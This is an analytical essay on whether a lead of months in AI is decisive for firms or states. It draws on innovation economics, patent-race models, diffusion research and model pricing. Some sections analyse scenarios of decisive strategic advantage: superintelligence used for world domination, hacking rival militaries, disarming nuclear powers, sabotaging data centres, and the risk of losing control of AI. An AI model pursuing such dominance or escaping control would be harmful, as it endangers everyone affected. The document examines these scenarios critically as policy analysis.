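Patents did little to slow copying outside the drug industry. Rivals imitated about 60 percent of the successful patented innovations within four years. The firms estimated that patents raised the cost of copying by about 30 percent for drugs, 10 percent for chemicals and 7 percent for electronics and machinery. In two cases, a patent would have made copying cheaper and quicker, because the firm would have had to disclose information it was keeping secret.

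### Whether a short lead still pays

Most of Mansfield's innovators expected imitators within a few years but still thought the product would be profitable. They had some reason to think so. Mansfield and his co-workers estimated returns on 17 industrial innovations and found a median of 25 percent for the firm and 56 percent for society as a whole. Two further studies, each of 20 innovations, found medians of 36 percent for the firm and 70 percent for society in one, and 24 and 99 percent in the other. Much of the benefit went to customers, imitators and others, but the innovating firms still did well.

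These samples could have favoured successes, but Mansfield also had records from one of America's largest companies, which estimated every year how much its innovations had added to profits. From 1960 to 1972 the company earned about 19 percent on its total investment in innovation. Followers can therefore erode a lead without making it a bad investment, so the last step of the erosion argument doesn't follow from the other three.

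Another kind of selection is harder to rule out. All these figures leave out innovations that firms abandoned because rivals would have copied them too easily. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, gives some idea of how many there might be. Firms in that study reported that they would not have introduced about half of their patented innovations without patent protection. Most of those were drugs, and outside the drug industry the share was under a quarter. So the prospect of easy copying discourages some innovation, but much less where firms have other ways to protect themselves.

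### Competitors arrive sooner than they used to

Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured how long competitors took to arrive after the commercial introduction of 46 major new products. The average fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. They attribute most of the decline to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the first mover's cost advantage. Growing markets also contributed to the decline.

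That is a tenfold fall in about 75 years. If it had continued at the same pace, the average would now be under a year. This is a crude extrapolation from a small sample, but it suggests that short leads began long before AI.

A competitor can enter a market without catching up, since its first product may be much worse than the original. For AI, the 3.4 years are closer to the time until another firm releases any chatbot than to the time until one matches the best chatbot, so they can't be used to estimate how long the first firm stays the best.

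### How often pioneers fail

Marketing researchers used to overestimate how well pioneers did. They typically asked the leading companies of the day whether they had been first to market, and those that said yes had about 30 percent of the sales in their category. This method missed every pioneer that had already gone out of business, and it relied on successful companies to be accurate about their own history.

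For *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Golder and Tellis went through 1,500 articles and 275 books to identify the historical pioneers in products such as colas, diapers, copiers and video recorders, according to the Los Angeles Times (1996). They found that 47 percent of the pioneers had failed. A critic interviewed by the newspaper thought this was too high, because many start-ups disappear when their owners sell them at a profit. The figure also needs to be compared with the failure rate of second and third entrants, because if they fail just as often, being first is not a disadvantage.

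Followers can overtake a pioneer by means other than copying. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) gives the example of Gillette, which overtook Star, the pioneer in razors, through continuing innovation. In freeze-dried coffee, Nestlé's Taster's Choice overtook the pioneer, Maxwell House's Maxim, by finding a better market position. Keeping its methods secret would not have protected either pioneer.

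Pioneers also do worse when technology improves quickly, since later entrants can start with better technology. Economists call this a vintage effect. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* reports that, across 36 product categories, pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where vintage effects were strong. In the 12 categories with data on what customers wanted, pioneers did better where customers cared most about variety and worse where they cared most about quality.

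AI seems to fit the unfavourable pattern, because its chips and methods improve rapidly and its users care a lot about quality. But vintage effects mainly hurt a pioneer that is stuck with its first design. A leading AI company replaces its models every few months and can use new methods as soon as its rivals can, although its older data centres still contain older chips. Franco, Sarkar and colleagues (2009) found that in high-technology industries with several generations of products, early entry helped only technically capable pioneers. A laboratory with a marginal lead may therefore benefit more from its ability to build the next model than from having been first to release the last one.

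### What a leader can hold on to

Montgomery and Lieberman's 1988 paper lists advantages for both first movers and late entrants. A first mover can gain experience and technology that others lack, get hold of scarce resources before anyone else, and win customers who then find it costly to switch. Abiri's opponents give nearly the same reasons for a durable AI lead, with data centres and chips as the scarce resources and software as what makes switching costly.

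Experience seems to protect a leader better than patents do. In a survey, managers in the semiconductor and computer industries rated patents far below lead time and the learning that comes from making a product early. This matches Mansfield's finding that know-how often made a product expensive to copy. But a leader can gain experience in the wrong thing. *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1998) points out that pioneers often miss the best opportunities because the technology and the market are still so uncertain, and that they may build up resources that turn out to be of limited use.

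How much any of this helps depends on how far ahead the first mover is. *Entry Timing Advantages* describes how researchers moved from asking which firm was first to asking about the order of entry and the lead time. A company three months ahead has little time to sign up customers who won't leave. It might buy scarce chips in those months, but its lasting advantage would then be the chips, which a follower with more money could have bought without ever being ahead.

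### From companies to countries

A company copies a product when it expects to profit. Mansfield found that imitators were less likely to enter within four years when copying was expensive, so a high cost of imitation protected the innovator. A high cost protects a country much less, because a government that feels threatened will pay for a matching weapon or AI model even if it costs more than the original did. Among rival states, a high cost of copying mostly delays the follower and drains its budget.

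The speed of leaks between companies is harder to apply to rival governments. Mansfield's firms mostly shared a country, a labour market and a set of professional societies. Rival governments can classify research, restrict travel and ban exports, which should slow leaks. But they also employ spies, and Mansfield's figures on the cost and time of copying cover only legal imitation. I don't expect the 12 to 18 months to apply to a secret military programme, and there is no obvious way to tell from the company data whether the true figure is longer or shorter.

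Pioneer failure rates hardly apply to states. Star lost its customers to a better razor, but a state that is first with a new capability doesn't go out of business when a rival improves on it. Vintage effects do apply to states, because a country that builds its data centres or missiles two years later can use newer designs.

A company that earns a 25 percent return on an innovation has done well even if its imitators earn 30 percent. Governments in a strategic contest, however, care about their position relative to each other, so benefits that Mansfield counted as a gain to society could count as a loss to the leader if they went to its rival. A company can go on selling a product that others also sell, but a government has no lasting advantage from a capability once its rival has it too. The leader's gain would therefore have to come from something it did while it was ahead.

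Some of the evidence compares countries directly. Mansfield reports that countries which spend more on research in an industry tend to start making a new product sooner, even when somebody else invented it. This is the absorptive capacity of the growth models at the level of a single industry. In the 1980s he also compared American and Japanese firms in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*. He found that Japanese firms tended to develop new products and processes faster and more cheaply, but only when the innovation was based on technology from outside the firm. Being good at following can thus be a national strength, but it doesn't automatically make a country good at leading.

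AI companies need to sell their models to earn anything from a lead, but selling gives rivals something to study. Chemical companies had a similar problem in the 1970s. Mansfield asked seven of them how they expected to use their new technology abroad in its first five years. They planned to rely on exports in 83 percent of cases for entirely new processes, but in only 4 percent for entirely new products, which they mostly expected to manufacture through foreign subsidiaries. They preferred to keep a new process at home and export what it made because it is much harder to catch a foreign firm copying a process than copying a product. An AI company does much the same thing when it sells access to a model but keeps the parameters and training methods private. This protects the leader only to the extent that rivals can't work out the process from the product.

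## The case that a small lead can be decisive

A follower that copies a capability within months doesn't undo what the leader did with it in the meantime. The strongest claim for small leads is that the leader could use those months to put itself permanently out of its rivals' reach. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined such a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for "complete world domination". Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the rivals of the day. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have allowed its owner to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now.

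The argument that a small lead in AI could bring such an advantage has four premises:

1. AI progress becomes very fast, because AI systems take over AI research.
2. At that speed, a lead of a few months is a large capability gap.
3. A gap that large gives the leader a military or economic means that its rivals cannot answer.
4. The leader uses this means before its rivals catch up or stop it.

Each of the four premises builds on the one before, so their probabilities multiply. If each is 80 percent likely given the earlier ones, the conclusion is 41 percent likely. At 50 percent each, it is 6 percent likely. But the lasting gain at stake is control of the world, or freedom from someone else's control, so even a 6 percent chance of it would be worth more than anything a company could earn in six months. Supporters therefore don't need to show that a small lead would probably be decisive.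 The same reasoning makes small chances of catastrophe matter, so a critic can accept much of the argument and still think that racing is a mistake.

### From months to decades

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this case in *The Free World Must Prevail*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the best human scientists, to act as billions of automated scientists and engineers. He thinks they could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

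Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War of 1991, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. The coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000.

His numbers are consistent for a lead of two or three years but not for one of six months. If a century of progress takes ten years, each year of lead equals ten years at the old pace, so a lead of two or three years matches the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years. A six-month lead equals only five years. For six months to match the coalition's lead, progress would have to be 40 to 60 times faster than the old pace, or a century in about two years.

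Aschenbrenner separately argues that "mere months" might be enough because of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. A few months could then separate AI at roughly human level from AI far above it. The first superhuman systems might be decisive on their own, by hacking a rival's military to shut it down, threatening every opposing leader with small drone swarms, or developing new biological weapons. These methods need much less manufacturing than a new air force, so even a short lead might leave enough time for them.

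Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this view the dominance doctrine and trace it through statements by AI executives and researchers. In the version they describe, AI eventually does nearly all AI research, and from then on the gap between leader and follower can only grow, so even a tiny lead would become permanent. They cite an investor presentation in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later rounds. Those rounds have barely begun, so it is too early to judge the prediction.

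### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic now makes a narrower claim in public. Its *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios for that year. In the first, the United States has tightened its controls on chip exports and made it harder for Chinese laboratories to distil American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China gets the capabilities of 2028 only in 2029 or 2030. In the second, the United States has done little and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster than America does, in both its economy and its military, and sells cheap models and data centres to much of the world. Democracies then have "no security advantages" in AI, although they developed the technology first.

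Anthropic therefore doesn't claim that a lead of a few months is decisive. In its second scenario, America still has the better models but gets no security from them. Anthropic values today's lead of several months as a chance to build a longer one. It argues that a country with more compute can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and that AI models will increasingly help to build their successors. It expects a continuing contest over rules, markets and military power rather than a race with a finish line. Even in the first scenario, the American lead falls well short of world domination, though it deters aggression, attracts allies and gives Washington leverage over Beijing.

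Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. It asks the government to keep chips from its Chinese competitors, punish them for learning from its models, and promote American AI abroad, including its own. It may still be right, but it wrote the scenarios to illustrate a recommendation and gives no probabilities for them. It also leaves out a scenario in which the US government does everything it asks and China keeps up anyway.

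### When a follower gives up

A small lead could be decisive even without any new weapon if it made the follower give up. Economists have studied this possibility in patent races, where the first firm to make a discovery takes most of the reward.

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) asked when a tiny head start is enough to make a rival drop out. They called this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. In their basic model, a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience. A firm working alone would expect a profit, but two firms that both worked until one succeeded would expect to lose money. The late starter may win by luck, but it can never overtake the early starter in experience.

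Suppose the prize is worth $10 million and each month of work costs a firm $3 million. A firm has a 10 percent chance of success in its first month, 30 percent in its second and 50 percent in every later month, and if two firms succeed in the same month, they split the prize. A firm working alone expects to make about $0.5 million. Two firms that start together and keep working expect to lose about $2 million each.

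Suppose one firm has already worked for a month without success when the other arrives. If both continue, the leader has about a two-thirds chance of winning and expects to make $0.9 million from then on, while the follower has a one-third chance and expects to lose $2.4 million. The leader does better by continuing whatever the follower does, so the follower can't scare it off by threatening to stay and does best to quit at once.

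The result changes if the follower can leapfrog the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues show two ways this can happen. When research has several stages, a less experienced firm may by luck make the preliminary breakthrough first, and the former leader may then drop out. Or firms may learn about each other's progress only after a delay, which lets a follower speed up before the leader can react.

A small lead is much less decisive when firms see each other's moves only after a delay. Suppose the prize is again $10 million. In each period a firm can advance one step for $1 million or two steps for $3 million, and it can't see its rival's choice until the period ends. The leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two steps away. If the leader takes one step, the follower can tie by taking two, and they share the prize. If the leader also takes two steps, it wins and the follower has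 wasted $3 million.

In equilibrium, both firms choose unpredictably. Each sprints 40 percent of the time; otherwise the leader takes the cheap step and the follower quits. At those odds, sprinting earns the follower nothing on average, because a 60 percent chance of $5 million only covers the cost. The leader expects $7 million at either pace.

If both firms had been one step from the finish, both would have sprinted and expected $2 million each. Being one step ahead is therefore worth an extra $5 million to the leader, while being one step behind cuts the follower's expected gain from $2 million to zero. The follower still sprints two times in five. Only a follower two or more steps behind always quits.

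The leader benefits when competitors see each other's progress with less delay. Halving the delay halves the largest gap at which a follower will still compete, and with no delay, any lead ends the race. A follower that hides its progress can therefore stay in the race longer. AI companies can test each other's released models but can't see the ones kept in-house, so they learn of each other's progress with a delay.

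How far ahead a leader must be also depends on who its rivals are. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition affects its behaviour only in the first stage, if at all. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, adds that a leader's safety depends on distance from the finish, how much each side values the prize, how heavily each discounts the future and how efficiently each does research.

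Vickers also solved a race that works like a tug-of-war, in which the prize goes to whoever gets a certain number of stages ahead. Each side's effort determines its chance of completing the next stage. His formulas give these results, with effort measured against what each side puts in when they are level:

| Lead | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Chance that the leader completes the next stage |
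|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 stage | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 2 stages | 50% | 12.5% | 80% |
| 3 stages | 12.5% | 1.6% | 89% |

If a side needs to get three stages ahead to win, these odds give it an 81 percent chance of winning once it is one stage ahead and 96 percent once it is two ahead. A later paper, Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), also reports that the leader tries harder than the follower and that both try harder as the gap narrows.

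A small lead is very valuable in these models mostly because it discourages the follower. A firm quits when the prize isn't worth the cost, but a government that believes its survival is at stake may spend almost any amount. The followers in the models also learn nothing from the leader's work, whereas a follower in AI can borrow much of it. Chinese laboratories have kept competing while months behind, so preemption is a poor description of the contest so far.

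Another of Vickers's models looks more like a contest between rival states. One side wants the prize, while the other only wants to stop the first from winning it. This limited aim gives the second side a strategic advantage, and it can sometimes deter even an opponent that is closer to the finish, values the prize more and does research more efficiently. A government that fears a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage has much the same aim, and it can block the rival in ways that no law-abiding firm can.

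### How large a gap a few months could make

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine the case for a decisive lead more closely than most critics do. The two philosophers oppose racing but accept, for the sake of argument, that AI may become extremely powerful soon.

They regard it as an open question whether anyone could pull far enough ahead. Extra compute and data may bring diminishing returns, which would make it harder to push the frontier forward than to catch up with it. But AI systems may discover more efficient ways to train their successors, which could then discover even better ones. The leader could gain a lot from this loop even if extra compute and data stopped helping, unless the discoveries also became harder to make. Laboratories already use AI in their own research, but how much it speeds them up is disputed.

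If AI progress became very fast, a follower's capability gap could become enormous even if its lag in months stayed the same. *Situational Awareness Summarized* says Aschenbrenner predicts a decade of AI progress in a single year. At that pace, a follower six months behind the leader would be behind by five years of ordinary progress. In an abstract for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024) seminar, Aschenbrenner describes the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as a move from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student.

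Borrowing reduces the effect of speed but does not cancel it. The lag might even shrink, as it did in the Nelson–Phelps example, but the gap in level would still widen.

Theft could cancel a small lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest protects a company against the most determined operations by well-resourced states. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and they couldn't reach four or five within a few months. A state that steals the leader's trained parameters closes the whole capability gap at once, however fast the frontier is moving, if it has the skill and compute to use them. Aschenbrenner shares the concern and warns that China could steal an automated AI researcher, start its own intelligence explosion and overtake the United States by being less cautious. He therefore wants the laboratories locked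 down, and his argument for a decisive lead depends on security that he thought they lacked.

### Whether rivals would have an answer

A large capability gap doesn't guarantee a weapon that rivals can't counter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. An actor at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 without being able to dominate one at level 29, and there may be no single level that brings victory over everyone just below it. A supporter can reply that an intelligence explosion would put many levels between rivals who are only months apart. If the leader gained two levels a month, a six-month lead would be 12 levels. Nobody knows whether that would be enough, or whether progress would continue at that rate.

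Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's study of earlier general-purpose technologies suggests that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Armies need large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics has advanced slowly. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to solve this by producing millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He also expects growth of tens of percent a year, which would leave rivals' economies far behind within a decade. Neither helps much if the lead is short, because an economy growing at 30 percent a year is only 14 percent larger after six months, and a follower that automates its factories six months later will be growing just as fast.

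Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for this argument, because a country with a few surviving warheads can still inflict terrible damage. Iraq had none in 1991, so the Gulf War can't show what a technological lead would achieve against a nuclear power. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome even a nuclear deterrent. In his account, better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage them, and cheap interceptors would stop any remaining missiles. As evidence for missile defence, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders stopped about 99 percent of some 300 missiles.

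If the first barrier stopped 99 percent of 300 missiles, three would still get through, which would be a catastrophe if they carried nuclear warheads. With a second barrier that is equally effective and fails independently of the first, the chance that any missile gets through falls to about 3 percent. A disarming strike is therefore possible in principle. But the leader would have to trust those figures before attacking, even though nobody had used the systems against a nuclear power, and a single weakness that affected both barriers would invalidate the 3 percent estimate.

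Like Aschenbrenner, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI could help to locate warheads and submarines and to attack the systems that command them. But they draw a different lesson, because a government that fears losing its weapons may put them on hair-trigger alert and react to ambiguous warnings. The follower could do this before the leader's new capability is finished.

The argument depends most on the premise that the leader gains a capability nobody can counter. If that is true, a lead of weeks could be decisive, because the leader would need to strike only once. Otherwise, very fast progress gives the leader a large advantage that lasts only as long as the lead. This premise also has the least evidence, since no country has ever disarmed a major nuclear power and most of the weapons involved don't exist yet.

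### Acting in time

A leader would have to develop such a weapon, produce it and decide to use it before its rivals caught up. Software would be the quickest to field. Anthropic expects governments to be able to field new AI capabilities within weeks rather than years in areas such as finding software vulnerabilities. Deciding to use a weapon may take longer than building it, and some leaders never act. The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't use them to stop the Soviet programme.

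Rivals may act before a lead becomes decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state that saw a rival about to gain a decisive strategic advantage would have strong reasons to sabotage the rival's AI projects or fire missiles at its data centres. Either could halt the work at a particular site almost immediately. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed a system of deterrence based on this threat, called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which nobody would build superintelligence because everyone would expect rivals to wreck the attempt.

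Sabotage may be less reliable than that suggests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that destroying a data centre doesn't destroy better algorithms or chip designs, so attacks could delay progress but probably not stop it. AI may also help companies find and fix weaknesses until cyberattacks and covert sabotage no longer work. That would leave only missiles, and a state might hesitate to fire them at a nuclear power, or fire them after misjudging what a rival was training. They concede that none of their objections to a decisive strategic advantage is conclusive. In their payoff table, the value of racing against a rival who holds back falls only from 4 to 3, which is also the value of mutual restraint. They intend these numbers only as a ranking, but in that ranking racing alone is no longer better than mutual restraint.

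Aschenbrenner hopes the United States can avoid a last-minute attack by offering China a deal. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would promise China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits if China accepted limits on dangerous technology. But China would have to believe the promise, and a country that will soon be able to dominate everyone can't easily prove that it won't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible when a state can't make such a promise believable. The offer would also come when China's reasons to attack were strongest.

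A leader also needs time to check that it controls what it has built. Aschenbrenner suggests that it might have to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make its systems safe, and he thinks a two-month lead would leave no margin. A leader two months ahead that paused for six would fall four months behind a rival that didn't. If it pressed on, it would run a greater risk of losing control of its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that no country would hold a decisive strategic advantage if that happened.

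## The case that cheap and widely used technology matters more than being first

A lead in AI would have to prove decisive within months. Earlier technologies changed the balance of power over decades, which gave rivals plenty of time to copy them. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that such technologies most benefit the country that adopts them most widely, whoever invented them. He calls this adoption "diffusion". The Elliott School's introduction to his book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), contrasts his view with theories that centre on the moment of invention.

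Ding argues that the gains from general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which have so many uses that they change most industries, go to the country with enough ordinary engineers and common standards to use them throughout the economy. These technologies take decades to raise productivity, and no country can keep them to itself for that long. He therefore thinks they don't fit the older theory that a country rises by dominating a fast-growing new industry and collecting the profits.

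If one country's AI makes workers 30 percent more productive but only 10 percent of them use it, the economy gains 3 percent. A rival with weaker AI that makes workers 25 percent more productive gains 5 percent if 20 percent of its workers use it. To match that without more users, the first country would need AI that makes workers 50 percent more productive.

### The United States and Germany

Between 1870 and 1914, Germany led in chemicals, the most scientific of the new industries. Its companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes, and American textile mills relied on them until the First World War cut off supplies. Yet the United States replaced Britain as the most productive economy, so leading the newest industry was not enough to put Germany first.

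Ding credits a less glamorous technology, machine tools that cut metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts. American manufacturers used them for guns, then for sewing machines, bicycles and cars. Colleges funded by federal land grants trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. Engineers also agreed on standard sizes for screws and other parts, which made it easier for one industry to adopt another's methods. Germany had better chemists but was slower to spread the new machine methods across its factories.

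The case is less encouraging for followers than it seems. Americans invented many of the machine tools they used, and they had a huge home market and cheap raw materials. Germany's lead in chemistry wasn't enough, but this doesn't show whether America could have lagged in machine tools and still won by using them more. Ding also limits his claim, saying in a 2025 podcast from the think tank ECIPE that his book examines how technology produced Britain's rise, if technology drove it, and doesn't offer an overall explanation of why Britain became a great power.

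### How long adoption has taken

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long after invention countries started using 15 major technologies, from steamships to the internet. The average across 166 countries was 45 years. In an earlier version (Comin and Hobijn, 2008), the average was 47 years and the median was 35.

Records rarely show when a country first used a technology, so researchers inferred the date from the shape of the curve of its later use. Use climbs steeply at first and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still steep probably started recently. For steam and motor merchant ships, this method gives 1813 for the United States, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. It gives 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

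Countries have adopted new technologies increasingly quickly over the past two centuries. For every ten years later a technology was invented, countries adopted it 4.3 years faster on average. Half the countries in the sample had personal computers and the internet within 15 years. But these dates mark when a country began to use a technology, and most firms there may have started much later.

Comin and Hobijn also convert delay into lost income. They divide technology's growth rate, 1.4 percent a year in the United States, by labour's share of income, 0.7, because better technology also attracts more capital. By this measure, each year of delay lowers a country's income per head by about 2 percent, so a six-month delay lowers it by about 1 percent and a ten-year delay by about 18 percent. This is the strongest argument for caring more about adoption than about a marginal lead, since countries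 have differed in adoption by decades.

This argument depends on technology improving at its usual pace. If AI made technology improve ten times as fast, a six-month delay would lower income by about 10 percent, and a lead would matter much more. Ding evidently expects something closer to the usual pace. In *China vs. USA* (2026), an interview with the South China Morning Post, he predicts that a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades will decide the contest.

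### China's plan

The blog Astral Codex Ten describes China's "fast follow" strategy as a response to its chip shortage. China is trying to match American chip production, which its planners expect to take about ten years. Until then, they accept less compute and weaker models, and use smuggled chips and American discoveries to keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five. Meanwhile, they put the models they have into robots, drones, factories and weapons as fast as they can. The account relies mostly on private conversations, so it is weak evidence of what the planners believe.

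China's published policy also emphasises wide use of AI. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes the "AI+ Initiative", which China's cabinet issued in August 2025 and which sets targets for using AI in industry, science and public services. Chan likewise told the House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve many sectors and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* explains the theory behind this approach, which is that models fitted to particular commercial needs should produce gains sooner than frontier models, and those gains could then pay for better models and data centres.

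Luong thinks wide use could also improve the technology directly. In one loop, Chinese laboratories publish their models, developers around the world adapt them, and the laboratories learn from the results. In another, factories and robots that run on these models produce data that American laboratories can't easily get. Export controls on chips do little to interrupt this second loop. These loops would give the follower the kind of lasting gain that a lead in capability is supposed to bring. Luong says only that such data "may compound" into an advantage, and doesn't measure how much it has improved any model.

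It is uncertain how far Beijing planned the open releases. Luong leaves open whether China chose this path or adapted to a shortage of chips. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, attributes the releases to competition between companies. Alibaba published its Qwen models to sell cloud services, and DeepSeek published its models to attract researchers.

Publishing a model doesn't in itself put China ahead in using it, because American companies can download it too. Graylin notes that Cursor, an American maker of coding software, built its Composer 2 model on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Any Chinese advantage in adoption has to come from things harder to acquire, such as factories, engineers and management.

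### Who is ahead in use

Klaassen and McDonald cite Ding's principle that wide deployment matters more than small gains in performance, and think China may already be years ahead. They point out that China installs more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and runs 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction. They also cite a survey in which 72 percent of Chinese respondents said they trust AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States.

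In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, Ding (2023) said that China is far from being a science and technology superpower once its ability to spread technology is taken into account. He later argued in an interview with The Wire China that the United States is better at spreading technology. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, Ding says China has a "diffusion deficit", in which a rising power innovates well but spreads technology poorly and is therefore less likely to keep rising.

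Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Robots and automated ports show that China is very good at automating manufacturing and transport, but many of those machines would work without a modern language model. Ding's judgment covers the whole economy, and he testified before most companies had used language models. Klaassen and McDonald report that only 40 percent of firms in the United States and Europe have built AI into their work, and that one study found no measurable effect on profit in 95 percent of American deployments. These numbers show that Western adoption is shallow, but Klaassen and McDonald give no matching figures for China, so its adoption may not be any deeper.

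Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that embedding AI throughout Chinese society could bring great growth but also speed up social unrest.

Graylin's example of slow adoption is the American military, which can take more than 12 months to approve a model for secret work. He cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old. If American laboratories reached a capability six months before Chinese ones, but American forces needed 12 months to approve it and Chinese forces needed three, the Chinese military would have it in service three months earlier. Graylin says Chinese agencies face far fewer testing delays, but he gives no figures.

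### The cost of a finished task

Near-frontier models are much cheaper to use than frontier ones. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Amazon charges $1 and $3 for Ergo, an open-weight model it released on 1 December 2026, according to Under30CEO's *Open Weight Models Get a Cheap U.S. Contender in Amazon Ergo*. By Amazon's own tests, Ergo ranks first or second among open models at coding, but the closed flagships still score higher.

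Suppose a coding task takes a million tokens of input and 100,000 of output. One attempt costs $12 with Fable and $1.30 with Ergo, which is close to the $1.41 that Amazon reports as Ergo's average for a coding task. Some attempts fail, though, and somebody has to check each one. If a user retries until the task is done, then on average

cost of a finished task = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

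Nobody has published success rates for both models on the same work, so the table uses invented rates of 80 percent for Fable and either 50 or 70 percent for Ergo.

| Cost of checking one attempt | Fable, 80% success | Ergo, 50% success | Ergo, 70% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (automatic test) | $15.00 | $2.60 | $1.86 |
| $20 | $40.00 | $42.60 | $30.43 |
| $100 | $140.00 | $202.60 | $144.71 |

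When a computer can check the result for free, Ergo is by far the better buy, and would still be the better buy if it succeeded only 9 percent of the time. When a person has to check it, the cost of their time can soon outweigh the difference in price between the models. If Ergo succeeds 50 percent of the time, Fable becomes the better buy once a check costs more than about $16.50, or ten minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. If Ergo succeeds 70 percent of the time, it stays cheaper until a check takes about 44 minutes. A small difference in capability is therefore worth paying for mainly when expensive people supervise the work.

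The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is often false because a model that can't do a task may fail at it every time. Suppose Ergo always completes the same half of the tasks and never the others. It then makes sense to try Ergo once and send its failures to Fable. The average model bill falls from $12 to $7.30, but half the tasks now need a second check, so this saves money only if a check costs less than $9.40.

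Uncaught mistakes also strengthen the case for the stronger model. If users check nothing and Ergo fails half the time, Fable is worth the extra $10.70 whenever an uncaught mistake costs more than about $36.

Leaders can sell cheap models too. In September 2026 OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). At that price, the example task costs 15 cents, about a ninth of what it costs with Ergo. Luna is much weaker than OpenAI's flagship, but a leader that sells models at every price can also compete for simple work.

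### What buyers choose

Cheap models are very widely used. Graylin reports that in April 2026 four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between models, were Chinese. Users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times. But OpenRouter's customers are the most likely to shop around, and its rankings leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

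*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that open models only recently became good enough for serious work. It says that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for anything of economic value in early 2025, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic so much money. By August 2026, Fireworks, a company that runs open models for others, was handling more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March.

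Token counts are a poor measure of spending. At Ergo's prices, 40 trillion tokens of new input would cost $40 million, but the same number of tokens already stored from earlier requests would cost $1.2 million. Agents that work over many steps reread the same material repeatedly, so much of the traffic may be billed at the lower price.

Customers have spent heavily on the leading companies' models even when rivals charged a fraction of the price. Anthropic's annual revenue rate passed $65 billion about 15 months after the general release of its coding agent, Claude Code, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Luong reports that in January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost four times as much as Kimi K2.5, although both scored 47 on the same index of capability. Few buyers would have paid the difference if they had regarded the two models as equal.

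Anthropic's customers may have been paying for something other than the model's capability. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work even though Kimi K3 scored higher in their tests. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and largely to benchmarks that don't match real work. Some companies also hesitate to depend on a Chinese supplier. The $5.4 billion a month is therefore an upper limit on what Anthropic earned from being slightly ahead, and probably a generous one. It is also revenue, so it doesn't account for the cost of chips and research.

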